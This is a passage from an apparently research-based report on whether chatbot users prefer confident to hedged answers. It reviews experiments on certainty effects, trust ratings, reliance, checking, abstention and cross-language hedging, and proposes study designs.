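| Penalty, from 90% to 100% | Demand $10 off | Demand $25 off |
| Penalty, from 60% to 70% | Demand $14 off | Demand $13 off |

Someone who simply likes certainty would pay extra for a certain saving but would also accept a certain penalty for less than $10 off.

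Participants in the main version must not be able to check the answers, because checking can produce the same pattern as the certainty effect. The $10 check described earlier always finds a method that saves $100. A user who weights outcomes by probability would check at both 60% and 70% and end up with $90 either way, so swapping a 60% answer for a 70% one is worth nothing. At 90%, the user can expect $90 with or without a check. At 100%, the user gets $100 without checking, so swapping a 90% answer for a 100% one is worth $10. This user values only the swap to certainty, despite giving certainty no extra weight. A separate group could be allowed to check, to measure how much checking adds to the preference for certain answers.

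People may also prefer certain answers because of what they believe about each answer's accuracy. Ambuehl and Li (2018), in *Belief updating and the demand for information*, found that people disproportionately prefer information that may yield certainty, and traced this mainly to how they update their beliefs. Studies should therefore ask participants to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. If participants think an answer marked "90%" has only a 75% chance of being right, they may give up a lot for certainty because of that belief rather than a decision weight.

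The experiment should also include direct choices, since McGranaghan and colleagues found that valuations and choices can disagree. One could be the tax example's choice between a sure saving of $80 and a 90% chance of saving $100. Another could be between a 70% chance of saving $80 and a 60% chance of saving $100, where the 1992 estimates favour the chance of $100. Under expected utility theory, someone who prefers the sure $80 in the first choice would not prefer the chance of $100 in the second.

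Tests of the certainty effect should use amounts large enough to matter, because trivial savings could hide an effect that would appear with larger ones. The 2019 dissertation *(When) Do Consumers Prefer Uncertainty?* found that uncertain promotions, such as a 10% chance of getting a product free, did relatively better than equivalent sure discounts only when the sure discounts felt small.

### Varying the tone, the wording and the stakes

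Eight groups would cover every combination of two tones, two ways of expressing confidence, and savings or penalties. Each participant would still answer both swap questions, so the main comparison would be between each person's two answers.

To vary tone without changing the stated confidence, a brisk version of an answer could open with "Here is the method" and a halting one with "Well, let me see". The halting version should not say "I'm not sure", which would contradict a stated confidence of 100%. Both versions should avoid first-person claims about confidence, because people find impersonal claims of certainty more credible, according to *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024). Participants could then say how much they would pay to get the brisk version when both versions have the same chance of being right.

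The vague wording would use phrases such as "very likely" instead of numbers. Participants should first say what percentage each phrase means to them. The experimenter can then offer to replace the phrase with that percentage, so that any amount they pay is for precision and not for better odds. Half the participants should see the phrase and the number side by side, and half should value only one of them, to test whether comparing the two affects how people value them.

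| Explanation | Swap from 90% to 100% | Halting tone, same odds | Vague phrase for the same odds | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | Worth more than 60% to 70% | No effect | No effect | Certainty becomes unattractive |
| Liking for certainty as such | Worth more than 60% to 70% | No effect | No effect | Certainty stays attractive |
| Confidence heuristic | No special jump | Less attractive | Less attractive if it sounds hesitant | Brisk tone still preferred |
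| Ambiguity aversion | No special jump | No effect | Less attractive, mainly side by side | Number probably still preferred |
| Avoiding work | Special jump only if users can check | Less attractive only if it prompts checking | Less attractive only if it prompts checking | Plain answer still preferred |

The entry for ambiguity aversion under penalties is the least certain, because the bets described above all offered prizes. More than one explanation can also be true. For example, a participant might give up $25 for certainty and another $5 for a brisk tone, and the experiment would then measure how much each contributes.

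A known set of 100 answers makes the odds credible, but ordinary chats don't provide one. Another group could see the same replies with only the model's stated confidence. If these participants sacrifice less to move from 90% to 100%, and their estimates show that they don't believe the 100%, the certainty effect may occur in gambles but have little influence on how people respond to chatbots.

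## Measuring whether users rate hedged answers lower

A simpler way to test for a preference is to show people chatbot answers that express different amounts of doubt and ask how much they trust or like each answer. These ratings can't distinguish the certainty effect from other explanations for a preference, but they do show how large the preference is.

### First impressions of a single answer

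Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026) showed 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least once a month a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. The wrong plant answer recommended daily watering and direct sunlight, and the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

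Each participant saw one of six versions:

- The answer alone.
- The answer with a text label stating high or low confidence.
- The same label in a more prominent chat bubble.
- A confidence of 85% or 30%.
- Icons showing the answer's sources.
- Source icons, plus wording that expressed high confidence ("Plant experts agree") or low confidence (advice to double-check).

Participants looked at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds, then rated the answer's accuracy, their trust in the chatbot and their overall impression of it from 1 to 5. Next, they learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust and overall impression again.

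About 4,100 people saw a version of an answer that expressed either high or low confidence. On average, they rated its accuracy at 3.77 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. With so many participants, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about 0.17 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the high-confidence group would give a higher rating than one from the low-confidence group roughly 55% of the time, counting ties as half.

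The table compares this with other differences in the experiment. The option named first in each row got the higher ratings.

| Comparison | What people rated | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| High or low confidence | Accuracy, before learning the truth | 0.17 |
| Right or wrong answer | Accuracy, before learning the truth | 0.16 |
| Text label or percentage | Trust, before learning the truth | 0.13 |
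| Gardening or medical question | Trust, before learning the truth | 0.25 |
| Right or wrong answer | Trust, after learning the truth | 1.94 |
| Right or wrong answer | Overall impression, after learning the truth | 2.40 |

The first two rows are almost equal. Participants were so poor at spotting wrong answers that an answer's stated confidence influenced their accuracy ratings as much as its actual correctness did.

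Even so, they gave the stated confidence very little weight. A crude benchmark is to treat a rating of 1 as a 0% chance of being right and a rating of 5 as 100%. Someone who took the percentages literally would rate an 85% answer at 4.4 and a 30% answer at 2.2, a gap of 2.2 points. The observed gap, averaged over all the formats, was about a fifteenth of that, and it did not differ significantly between percentages and the other formats. This broadly agrees with Li and Steyvers' estimate that people new to an AI greatly overestimate its accuracy when its stated confidence is low.

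The certainty effect is a poor explanation for the gap in ratings between the 30% and 85% answers. Neither percentage represents certainty, and anyone who believes the label at all should rate the 85% answer higher.

The gap also probably overstates how much hedging lowers the rating of a plain answer. Warren and colleagues compared high confidence with low confidence and excluded people who saw a plain answer. If ratings for plain answers fall between the two, adding a hedge lowers the rating by less than 0.15 points. Across the whole experiment, ratings often did not differ between answers with indicators and answers alone.

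The experiment has other limits. Each participant saw only one static screenshot, which is a weak substitute for a conversation. Participants had no decision to make, so they had little reason to care about the stated confidence. A user who has to act on an answer might care more. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes a chatbot.

### What people say they want

When asked directly, many people say they want to know when a chatbot's answer is uncertain. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes and 42% for role-play and games.

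The confidence indicators did not have a larger effect on medical answers in the experiment. Warren and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller for these answers, though they found no significant interaction between topic and confidence level. People trusted the medical answers less than the others, whichever indicator they saw.

Stated preferences also differed from ratings on format. In interviews with eight AI users aged 16 to 29, most preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because a number seemed more exact. In the experiment, participants initially trusted the version with percentages least. The interview sample was small and young, and the interviewees saw the formats side by side, whereas each participant in the experiment saw only one.

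The interviews also showed that people read the same number in conflicting ways. An answer marked "85% confident" could mean any of these:

- The answer has an 85% chance of being right.
- 85% of the answer's content is right.
- 85% of the answer comes from the source it cites.

One interviewee took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer and she didn't need to. Several people switched between interpretations during a single interview.

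How people interpret a stated confidence of 85% matters for tests of prospect theory. Someone who thinks the answer has an 85% chance of being right faces a gamble. Someone who thinks 85% of its content is right sees some errors as certain, and someone who thinks the system has checked the answer may regard it as certain to be right. Researchers who vary the number without asking what people think it means could mistake differences in interpretation for differences in attitude to risk.

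### Doubt in the wording of an answer

A hedge in an answer is harder to miss than a label under it. Xu, Song and Lee (2025), in *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty*, tested hedges with 156 people playing Codenames, a game in which players work out which words on a board a clue refers to. A language model gave them advice that expressed low uncertainty (with phrases such as "I'm sure that"), medium uncertainty, or high uncertainty (with phrases such as "It could be"). Medium uncertainty produced the highest trust, satisfaction and game performance, whether the advice was more or less accurate.

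The medium level was plain text, so this result doesn't support moderate hedging. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that people were more satisfied with plain advice than with advice that had either hedges or expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", added. More confidence therefore isn't always better, even though people preferred plain answers to hedged ones.

That second finding is hard to reconcile with either the certainty effect or the confidence heuristic, because an answer that begins "I'm sure" should seem at least as certain as a plain one, and its speaker at least as competent. One possible reason is that a clue in Codenames often fits several words, so a claim to be sure may sound unjustified. The phrase may also draw attention to the possibility that the model is wrong, which a plain answer doesn't mention.

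Steyvers and colleagues found that people put more faith in answers beginning "I am sure" than in hedged ones, while Xu and colleagues compared that opening with plain text. The two results don't contradict each other, and together they suggest that a plain answer gets most or all of the benefit of sounding confident.

The sample was small for this kind of comparison. An experiment with three groups of 52 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations, which is more than three times the gap that Warren and colleagues found between high and low confidence. Detecting the smaller gap with the same probability would take nearly 600 people in each group. Either the wording mattered much more in Codenames than the labels did in the screenshots, or the smaller experiment probably exaggerated the difference.

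Other experiments found that hedged wording lowers ratings. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found that first-person hedges reduced people's confidence in the system. For *Framing the Machine*, Jacobsen, Hansen and Argot, three students at Aalborg University, showed each of 24 people both certain and uncertain answers. Participants judged the chatbot more competent when it sounded certain.

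The effect also appears in live conversation. In an experiment described in the Chinese-language article *人机互动中不确定性表达的双重效应* ("Dual Effects of Uncertainty Expression in Human-Computer Interaction"), 547 people discussed genetically modified food technology with a language model. When the model expressed high uncertainty, people trusted the information and its source less, and saw more risk and less benefit in the technology. Trust did not differ significantly by whether the model played a scientist, a journalist, an ordinary internet user or no role.

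The topic may explain part of this result. Uncertainty about whether a technology is safe is itself a reason to see it as riskier, so the hedges changed the message as well as how confident the speaker seemed. People in the high-uncertainty group also had longer conversations, despite their lower trust. The article attributes this to greater interest in learning more, but people may also have kept asking because the hedged replies left their questions unanswered.

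These results differ from those of Gaertig and Simmons, who found that people did not rate uncertain advice about sports lower overall. A hedge on a question with a known answer may look more like ignorance than a hedge about a future game. The first-person hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment also resemble "I am not sure," which did lower ratings of human advisers.

### Hedges that appear only on wrong answers

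In most of these experiments, whether an answer expressed doubt had little or no connection with whether it was right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), however, included a version of a collaborative task in which the AI hedged only on turns where it was wrong. On those turns, people's ratings of its confidence were 50 points lower than for the same AI without hedges, and their estimates of its correctness were 17 points lower. The hedges did not significantly affect how people responded to the correct turns.

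People clearly noticed the doubt, but their estimates of correctness fell only a third as much as their ratings of how sure the speaker was. The gap isn't necessarily an error, because a listener can recognise that a speaker is unsure and still think the speaker is probably right.

No real system could hedge this precisely, because the experimenters placed the hedges knowing which turns were wrong. In another version, the AI hedged based on its own estimate of its uncertainty. It flagged 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones, and none of the differences from the version without hedges were statistically significant. With numbers this small, a moderate effect could have gone undetected. But the results suggest that users won't reliably reward hedging unless the model is good at identifying when it is wrong.

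### Declining to answer

People like abstention, where the AI declines to answer, even less than a wrong answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 responses to general questions about subjects such as health, law and finance. Some responses were correct and others were false but plausible. The AI declined to answer none, a few or many of the questions, depending on the group.

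Participants were most satisfied with correct answers. They were more satisfied with false answers than when the AI declined to answer, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

This may have a simpler explanation than a taste for certainty. An answer that seems somewhat less accurate may still be right, while "I'm unable to answer that question" is certain not to help the user. The participants also only rated the answers and didn't act on them, so a false answer did them little harm. Someone who had taken the wrong dose of a drug because of a false answer would probably rate that answer differently.

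Nahar and colleagues also measured people's need for cognitive closure, meaning their desire for definite answers and dislike of ambiguity, which is close to a liking for certainty itself. If that liking explained why people preferred answers to abstention, the preference should have been stronger among people with a high need for closure. It wasn't stronger in their ratings of individual responses, but they did give lower overall ratings to an AI that declined questions, and they were worse at telling correct answers from false ones.

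Giving a reason for declining, such as missing or conflicting information, made people more satisfied when the AI declined only a few questions, but not when it declined many. Even the version that declined rarely and gave reasons had slightly lower average satisfaction than the version that always answered.

Participants were less satisfied with an AI that declined some questions, and they rated the answers it did give as no more accurate than those of an AI that never declined. An expert who admits ignorance might gain credibility because listeners infer that the expert speaks only when sure, but participants did not make this inference about the AI.

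The experiment had no hedged answers, so it doesn't show that people would rather have a false answer than a hedged one. Users lose much less from a hedge than from an abstention, because they still get an answer to consider.

### After users learn whether the answer was right

In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, learning whether the answer was right affected trust far more than any indicator did. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points when the answer turned out to be right and fell by 1.42 when it turned out to be wrong. Afterwards, trust in the chatbot was 1.94 standard deviations higher among people who had seen a right answer than among those who had seen a wrong one. A randomly chosen person from the first group would have higher trust than one from the second about 91% of the time.

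At this point, the six versions no longer differed by a statistically significant amount in either trust or overall impression. This comparison averaged over high and low confidence, so it shows that the format of the indicator stopped mattering, but it does not directly show that high and low confidence ended up equal.

The changes in trust suggest that people who saw low confidence may have started with less trust than those who saw high confidence. After people learned the truth, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points in the high-confidence group and 0.41 in the low-confidence group. The difference of about 0.15 points is the same size as the initial gap in perceived accuracy. If the initial gap in trust was similar, learning the truth would have removed it.

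Trust fell most when a confident answer turned out to be wrong. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge such errors harshly because the chatbot has broken an expectation it created. One 17-year-old interviewee said he would be very angry about a confident error and would probably stop using AI.

However, people who saw high confidence may have lost more trust only because they started with more. If two people start at 3.5 and 3.3 and both end at 2, the first has lost more trust, but both end up equally distrustful. A penalty for confident errors would leave people with less trust after a confident error than after a hedged one, and the size of the drop alone can't show that. Stated confidence did affect the change in trust differently for right and wrong answers, which a higher starting point alone wouldn't predict, but this interaction was tiny.

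In the earlier studies of witnesses and human advisers, confident speakers became less credible than hesitant ones after making errors. For chatbots, current evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that a confident tone loses most of its advantage when users learn the truth.

Users often never check a chatbot's answers. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 81% of people said they had come across inaccurate information from a chatbot in the past 30 days, but only 14 of the 1,000 respondents said they always verified its answers. A small advantage for confident answers can therefore last indefinitely on questions that users don't check, even if it disappears on those they do.

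Regular use can also change how people feel about hedging. *Missing Pieces* (2024) describes a field study in which gig drivers used an AI tool during their normal work. Some versions of the tool, which was not a chatbot, hedged by giving estimates as ranges. The table shows average trust scores for two versions.

| When drivers rated their trust | With ranges | Without ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the tool | 4.18 | 3.34 |
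| During daily use | 3.52 | 3.16 |
| After the study | 3.52 | 3.59 |

Before using the tool, drivers trusted it more when it gave ranges, the opposite of what most of the chatbot experiments found for hedges. This was the only statistically significant difference. By the end, the two scores were almost the same, though the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that they were equal. The later figures are also less reliable because drivers dropped out at different rates as the study went on.

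The study is still a reason not to assume that first impressions will last over long-term use. Nahar and colleagues tested people in a single sitting, and Warren and colleagues showed participants a single screenshot. A hedge that makes a chatbot slightly less appealing on the first day could make no difference a month later, once users have seen for themselves how often it is right.

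## Measuring what users do with hedged answers

Users' ratings of an answer do not always match how they rely on it. A user may find a hedge irritating but check the answer because of it, and so avoid a mistake. The slightly higher ratings that Warren and colleagues found for confident answers are therefore a poor guide to how often users act on wrong answers.

### Agreement, accuracy and checking

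Experiments on reliance usually show people an AI's answer and then ask for their own. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of questions on which someone submits the same answer as the AI. It overstates reliance, because people would sometimes have reached that answer anyway. To allow for this, researchers either add a comparison group without AI, or ask people to answer both before and after seeing the AI's answer and count the changes.

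Agreement with right answers and agreement with wrong ones also need separate counts. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. The user gains a point for acting on a right answer, loses a point for acting on a wrong one and scores nothing for rejecting an answer. These invented results show what hedging might do:

| Where the model hedges | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Points |
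|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 4 |
| On every answer | 5 of 7 | 1 of 3 | 4 |
| Only on the wrong answers | 7 of 7 | 1 of 3 | 6 |

With a hedge on every answer, over-reliance falls from three answers to one, but the user also rejects two right answers and ends up with the same score. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious errors are and what the user does after rejecting an answer. If the user lost two points for each wrong answer they acted on, hedging every answer would raise the score from 1 to 3. If they successfully looked up all four rejected answers, they would have nine right answers and one wrong one, but would have had to do four searches.

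An experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, produced a similar trade-off. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people who saw only the AI's prediction agreed with 62.5% of its right answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. People who also saw the AI's probabilities agreed with 55.0% of the right answers and corrected 35.0% of the wrong ones. Both changes were 7.5 points, but the figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so participants' overall accuracy fell from 48.5% to 47.0%.

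The trade-off between accepting right answers and correcting wrong ones is avoidable. When a language model wrote the explanations, people in the same experiment agreed with 89.2% of the right answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones.

### Hedges on medical answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer from memory. Three groups saw responses from a fictional AI search engine, and a fourth had no AI. Everyone could use other sources. Kim and colleagues took the AI responses, with small changes, from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong. One group saw only plain responses. For the other two, a random half of the responses contained a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for the other ("There is uncertainty, but it seems").

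| | Plain | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the right answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Reported using their own internet search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Desire to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

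First-person hedges lowered people's agreement with the AI by 6 points and raised the accuracy of their decisions by 9 points, and both changes were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same directions, but they were not significant. People who saw first-person hedges also had less desire to use the AI.

The group without AI did at least as well as any other, and nearly everyone in it searched the internet. On the four questions that the AI got wrong, 67% of people in the plain group gave the wrong answer, compared with 35% of people without AI. So about half of the plain group's wrong answers that look like over-reliance would probably have occurred without AI.

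The hedges appeared at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They could still raise people's accuracy because the AI was wrong half the time and any extra caution helped. In the first-person group, accuracy was about the same on hedged answers (75.7%) as on unhedged ones (73.6%), which suggests that the hedges made people warier of the whole system.

Impersonal hedges seem to have worked differently from first-person ones. People who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 70.9% of the hedged answers and 84.7% of the unhedged ones, a significant difference. In the first-person group, the figures were 73.4% and 79.5%, and the difference was not significant. Impersonal hedges may have made the unhedged answers look safer, which would explain why the group's overall agreement barely fell. The participants' explanations fit this account. When asked why the AI expressed doubt, 20.7%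 of the first-person group blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed hard questions or conflicting sources.

An exploratory analysis separated the questions that the AI got right from those it got wrong:

| | Accuracy without a hedge | Accuracy with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First-person, AI right | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| First-person, AI wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% |
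| Impersonal, AI right | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Impersonal, AI wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% |

The gains from hedging outweigh the losses when an AI is right half the time, but they may not when it is right more often. On these figures, randomly placed first-person hedges would start to lower users' accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time, and impersonal hedges would do so above about 57%. These are rough estimates, and neither hedged group did worse overall than the plain group on questions that the AI got right. But the experiment gives no reason to expect that a model with few errors would help its users by hedging indiscriminately.

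### When users have nothing better to go on

A hedge can make people doubt an answer without helping them find a better one. Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people 40 answers each from older models, asked how likely each answer was to be right, and compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence.

The models' internal confidence matched their accuracy much better than readers' estimates did, a difference Steyvers and colleagues call the calibration gap. Readers were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination, for which 0.5 is chance, was between 0.75 and 0.78 for the models' internal confidence but only about 0.6 for readers of the default explanations.

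Readers found longer explanations more convincing, but the added length did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words, while the shortest used about nine words to give only the answer and a statement of confidence. Across the three models, readers' discrimination was 0.54 for the long versions and 0.57 for the shortest, a difference that could be due to chance.

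Steyvers and colleagues also used their existing data to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Participants had seen "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure" attached to answers at every level of internal confidence, so the researchers kept only the cases where the wording and confidence matched. In those cases, participants' estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

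Their final answers were no more accurate, though. People answered the multiple-choice questions after seeing the AI's answers, and they chose the same answer as the AI 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right 39% of the time. Most of them lacked the specialist knowledge to do better. In the medical experiment, by contrast, people who doubted an answer could look it up.

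### Doubt attached to right advice

People can also fall back on their own answer. A study of logic puzzles by Fregosi and colleagues shows how much this depends on where the doubt appears. Participants solved each of 20 puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence and could change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study had been right about 26% of the time.

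The accuracy gains reported earlier, 20 points with calibrated labels and 2 with miscalibrated ones, combine the effects of two kinds of mistake. People can abandon a right answer for wrong advice, or keep a wrong answer despite right advice. Fregosi and colleagues computed an index for each mistake, in which a value above 1 means that the harmful response was more common than the helpful one.

| AI's stated confidence | Abandoned a right answer for wrong advice | Stayed wrong despite right advice |
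|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

A low-confidence label made people somewhat less likely to follow wrong advice, but those who had started with a right answer mostly kept it even when the AI was confidently wrong. The label had a much larger effect when the advice was right. People usually adopted right advice if it had a high-confidence label and usually rejected it if it had a low-confidence one.

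Two features of the design may exaggerate this drawback. Everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so the right answers with low labels may have belonged to puzzles where the AI's answer was harder to accept. Participants also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, unlike most people who ask a chatbot.

A match between label and accuracy made the advice useful, but participants' ratings of its usefulness depended mostly on whether the label was high. On a four-point scale, they rated the advice 2.48 when the label was high and 1.87 when it was low. The difference between calibrated and miscalibrated labels was much smaller, at 2.21 against 2.09.

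### Whether doubt makes people check

If users wanted certainty and could get it by checking, they should check other sources more often when an answer is hedged. In the medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges did this to some extent. They reported using their own internet search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the unhedged ones.

People may overreport how often they check sources. In the three groups with AI, people said they had based 64% to 72% of their answers on reading the linked sources, but they clicked a link on only 31% to 35% of the questions. Some may have counted reading the titles as reading the sources.

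*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, which reused many of these measures, found that showing uncertainty in detail can lead users to check answers less. Its 192 participants answered eight medical questions using responses from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, another saw a single uncertainty score for the whole response, a third saw a score for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw the model's less certain words highlighted in red.

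People who saw scores for the reasoning steps clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no uncertainty. They also searched the web less, on 24.7% of questions against 34.2%. They may have treated the scores as a check already done for them. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7%. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. The questions were hard, and the displays may have shown too little uncertainty on wrong answers because models are often overconfident.

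Real conversations show only a weak link between hedges and checking. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of chatbot responses and users' next messages. Where the response contained something checkable, 28.7% of users asked for support ("Are you sure?") or disputed it. When the response contained a hedge, the ratio of users who asked for support to users who carried on was 10% higher, and the same ratio for disputes was 4% higher.

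In conversations about technical problems, users were slightly more likely to ask the chatbot to support its answer, and less likely to dispute it, when the answer was hedged. Users may find less to dispute in an answer that is already hedged. But chatbots probably hedge more on hard questions, and users may query those answers more often whether or not they are hedged. The records also contain no clicks or web searches, so a user who looked the answer up without saying so counts as having accepted it.

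Confident wording may reduce critical reading, a kind of checking that needs no other source. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an image, a short scenario and an AI's moral judgement with its reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or contained an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail. Its tone was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "without doubt").

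| Tone | Reported an error in the reasoning | Agreement with the judgement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

The confident tone significantly reduced the share of people who reported an error but hardly changed agreement or trust, so a survey that measured only trust would have missed the effect. The percentages probably include people who read sound reasoning, 15.5% of whom also reported an error. Part of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms.

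Neither the certainty effect nor the confidence heuristic easily explains this result, because both predict that confident wording will make people more favourable to the answer, and here it didn't. The confident wording seems to have made people read less critically, and those who missed an error agreed with the judgement almost as much as those who were shown reasoning without errors. Moral judgements are an unusual test, however, because people already have opinions and can't look up the answer.

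### The same people in two languages

How much a hedge reduces reliance also depends on how often people hedge in ordinary speech. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese and tested them in that language and in English. Participants played the trivia game described earlier and saw only the opening of each AI answer.

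To estimate over-reliance, Rathi and colleagues multiplied two figures. One was how often people relied on confident openings. The other was how often a model's confident answers were wrong, which they measured on exam questions in each language. These are the results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a confident opening | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
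| The model's confident answers were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated over-reliance | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The product is a forecast, since nobody in the experiment acted on a complete wrong answer. It also assumes that people would rely on GPT-4o's exam answers as often as they relied on the openings of answers about geography. Newer models also make fewer mistakes. The comparison between languages is more informative than the totals.

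When instructed to express some degree of confidence, GPT-4o used a weak expression such as "I think" in 59% of its Japanese answers and about 4% of its English ones. The extra hedging may not protect Japanese users from overreliance, because the same bilingual people relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so a phrase that means "I think" is weaker evidence of doubt in Japanese.

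This is difficult to explain with decision weights, because the people and the options were the same in both languages and prospect theory gives no reason for a 70% chance to count for more in Japanese. It is easier to explain if participants took the Japanese wording to mean a higher chance of being right. A test of the certainty effect that used hedges instead of numbers could therefore give different results in different languages, even if people weighted probabilities the same way in all of them.

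### Advice that replaces "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether AI advice changes people's decision to answer a question at all. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them.

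The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that almost always got these questions wrong. In the first experiment, participants could send each question to the model. It failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the next three experiments used answers it had generated earlier. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically. The final three experiments paid some participants $0.10 for each right answer, deducted $0.10 for each wrong one, and left their pay unchanged for "I don't know".

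| Experiment | People | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
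| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses, a category that includes blank and meaningless answers. The share of right answers also fell, so some people must have missed questions they would have answered correctly without the advice.

Payment only partly restored "I don't know" answers. In experiment 2, it made no significant difference. Participants had read about the payment only once, and being asked for their confidence after every question may have encouraged them to guess. In experiment 3, Marcoccia and colleagues removed the confidence question and repeated the payment rule with each question. Payment then raised "I don't know" answers by 9 points without AI and by 6 points with it. They had predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of payment, but found no significant sign of this in any of the three experiments.

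Payment also made people more selective about advice. In experiment 3, they asked for advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions when paid, compared with 5.27 with no money at stake. In experiment 4, which always showed the advice, payment still doubled the share of right answers, so some people must have rejected the advice they saw.

The remaining over-reliance cost participants money. In experiment 3, paid participants with AI were right on 16% of questions and wrong on about 76%, which works out to a loss of 36 cents over the six questions. Those without AI lost about 3 cents, and declining every question would have avoided any loss.

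These results are evidence against a preference for certain outcomes. "I don't know" was the only option with a certain outcome, and advice led people to give it up and gamble on an answer. On the 1992 estimates, someone who stands to gain or lose the same amount should answer only when at least 79% sure. In experiment 2, paid participants with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, yet declined only 2% of the questions. The comparison is loose, since many individual ratings must have been above 79 and losing ten cents may not bother people much, but it gives no sign that participants were too cautious.

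A desire for a definite answer, however likely it is to be right, fits somewhat better. It can't be the whole explanation, because people without AI could have satisfied that desire by guessing and often chose not to. The confidence ratings suggest a simpler explanation, that people believed the advice. Without payment, average confidence was 29.6 in the group without AI and 75.9 in the group with it. Even if everyone who said "I don't know" had rated their confidence at zero, the others in the group without AI would have averaged only about 36.

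Participants may have had better reason to believe the advice than the results suggest. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that deferring to the AI could not have been sensible, because they had chosen questions it would get wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and they never learned whether an answer was right. They did know that chatbots answer many questions about films correctly, and three stronger models the researchers tried were often right on all but the hardest of the six questions. Nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the advice is usually right.

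The experiments also didn't vary how confident the advice sounded, so they can't show how much of the effect came from unhedged wording. Another group could see the same wrong answers prefaced with "I'm not sure, but". If "I don't know" responses became common again, the AI's apparent confidence would be responsible for the effect. If they stayed rare, having any answer to copy would be enough to produce it.

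## How users' preferences enter training and how to correct for them

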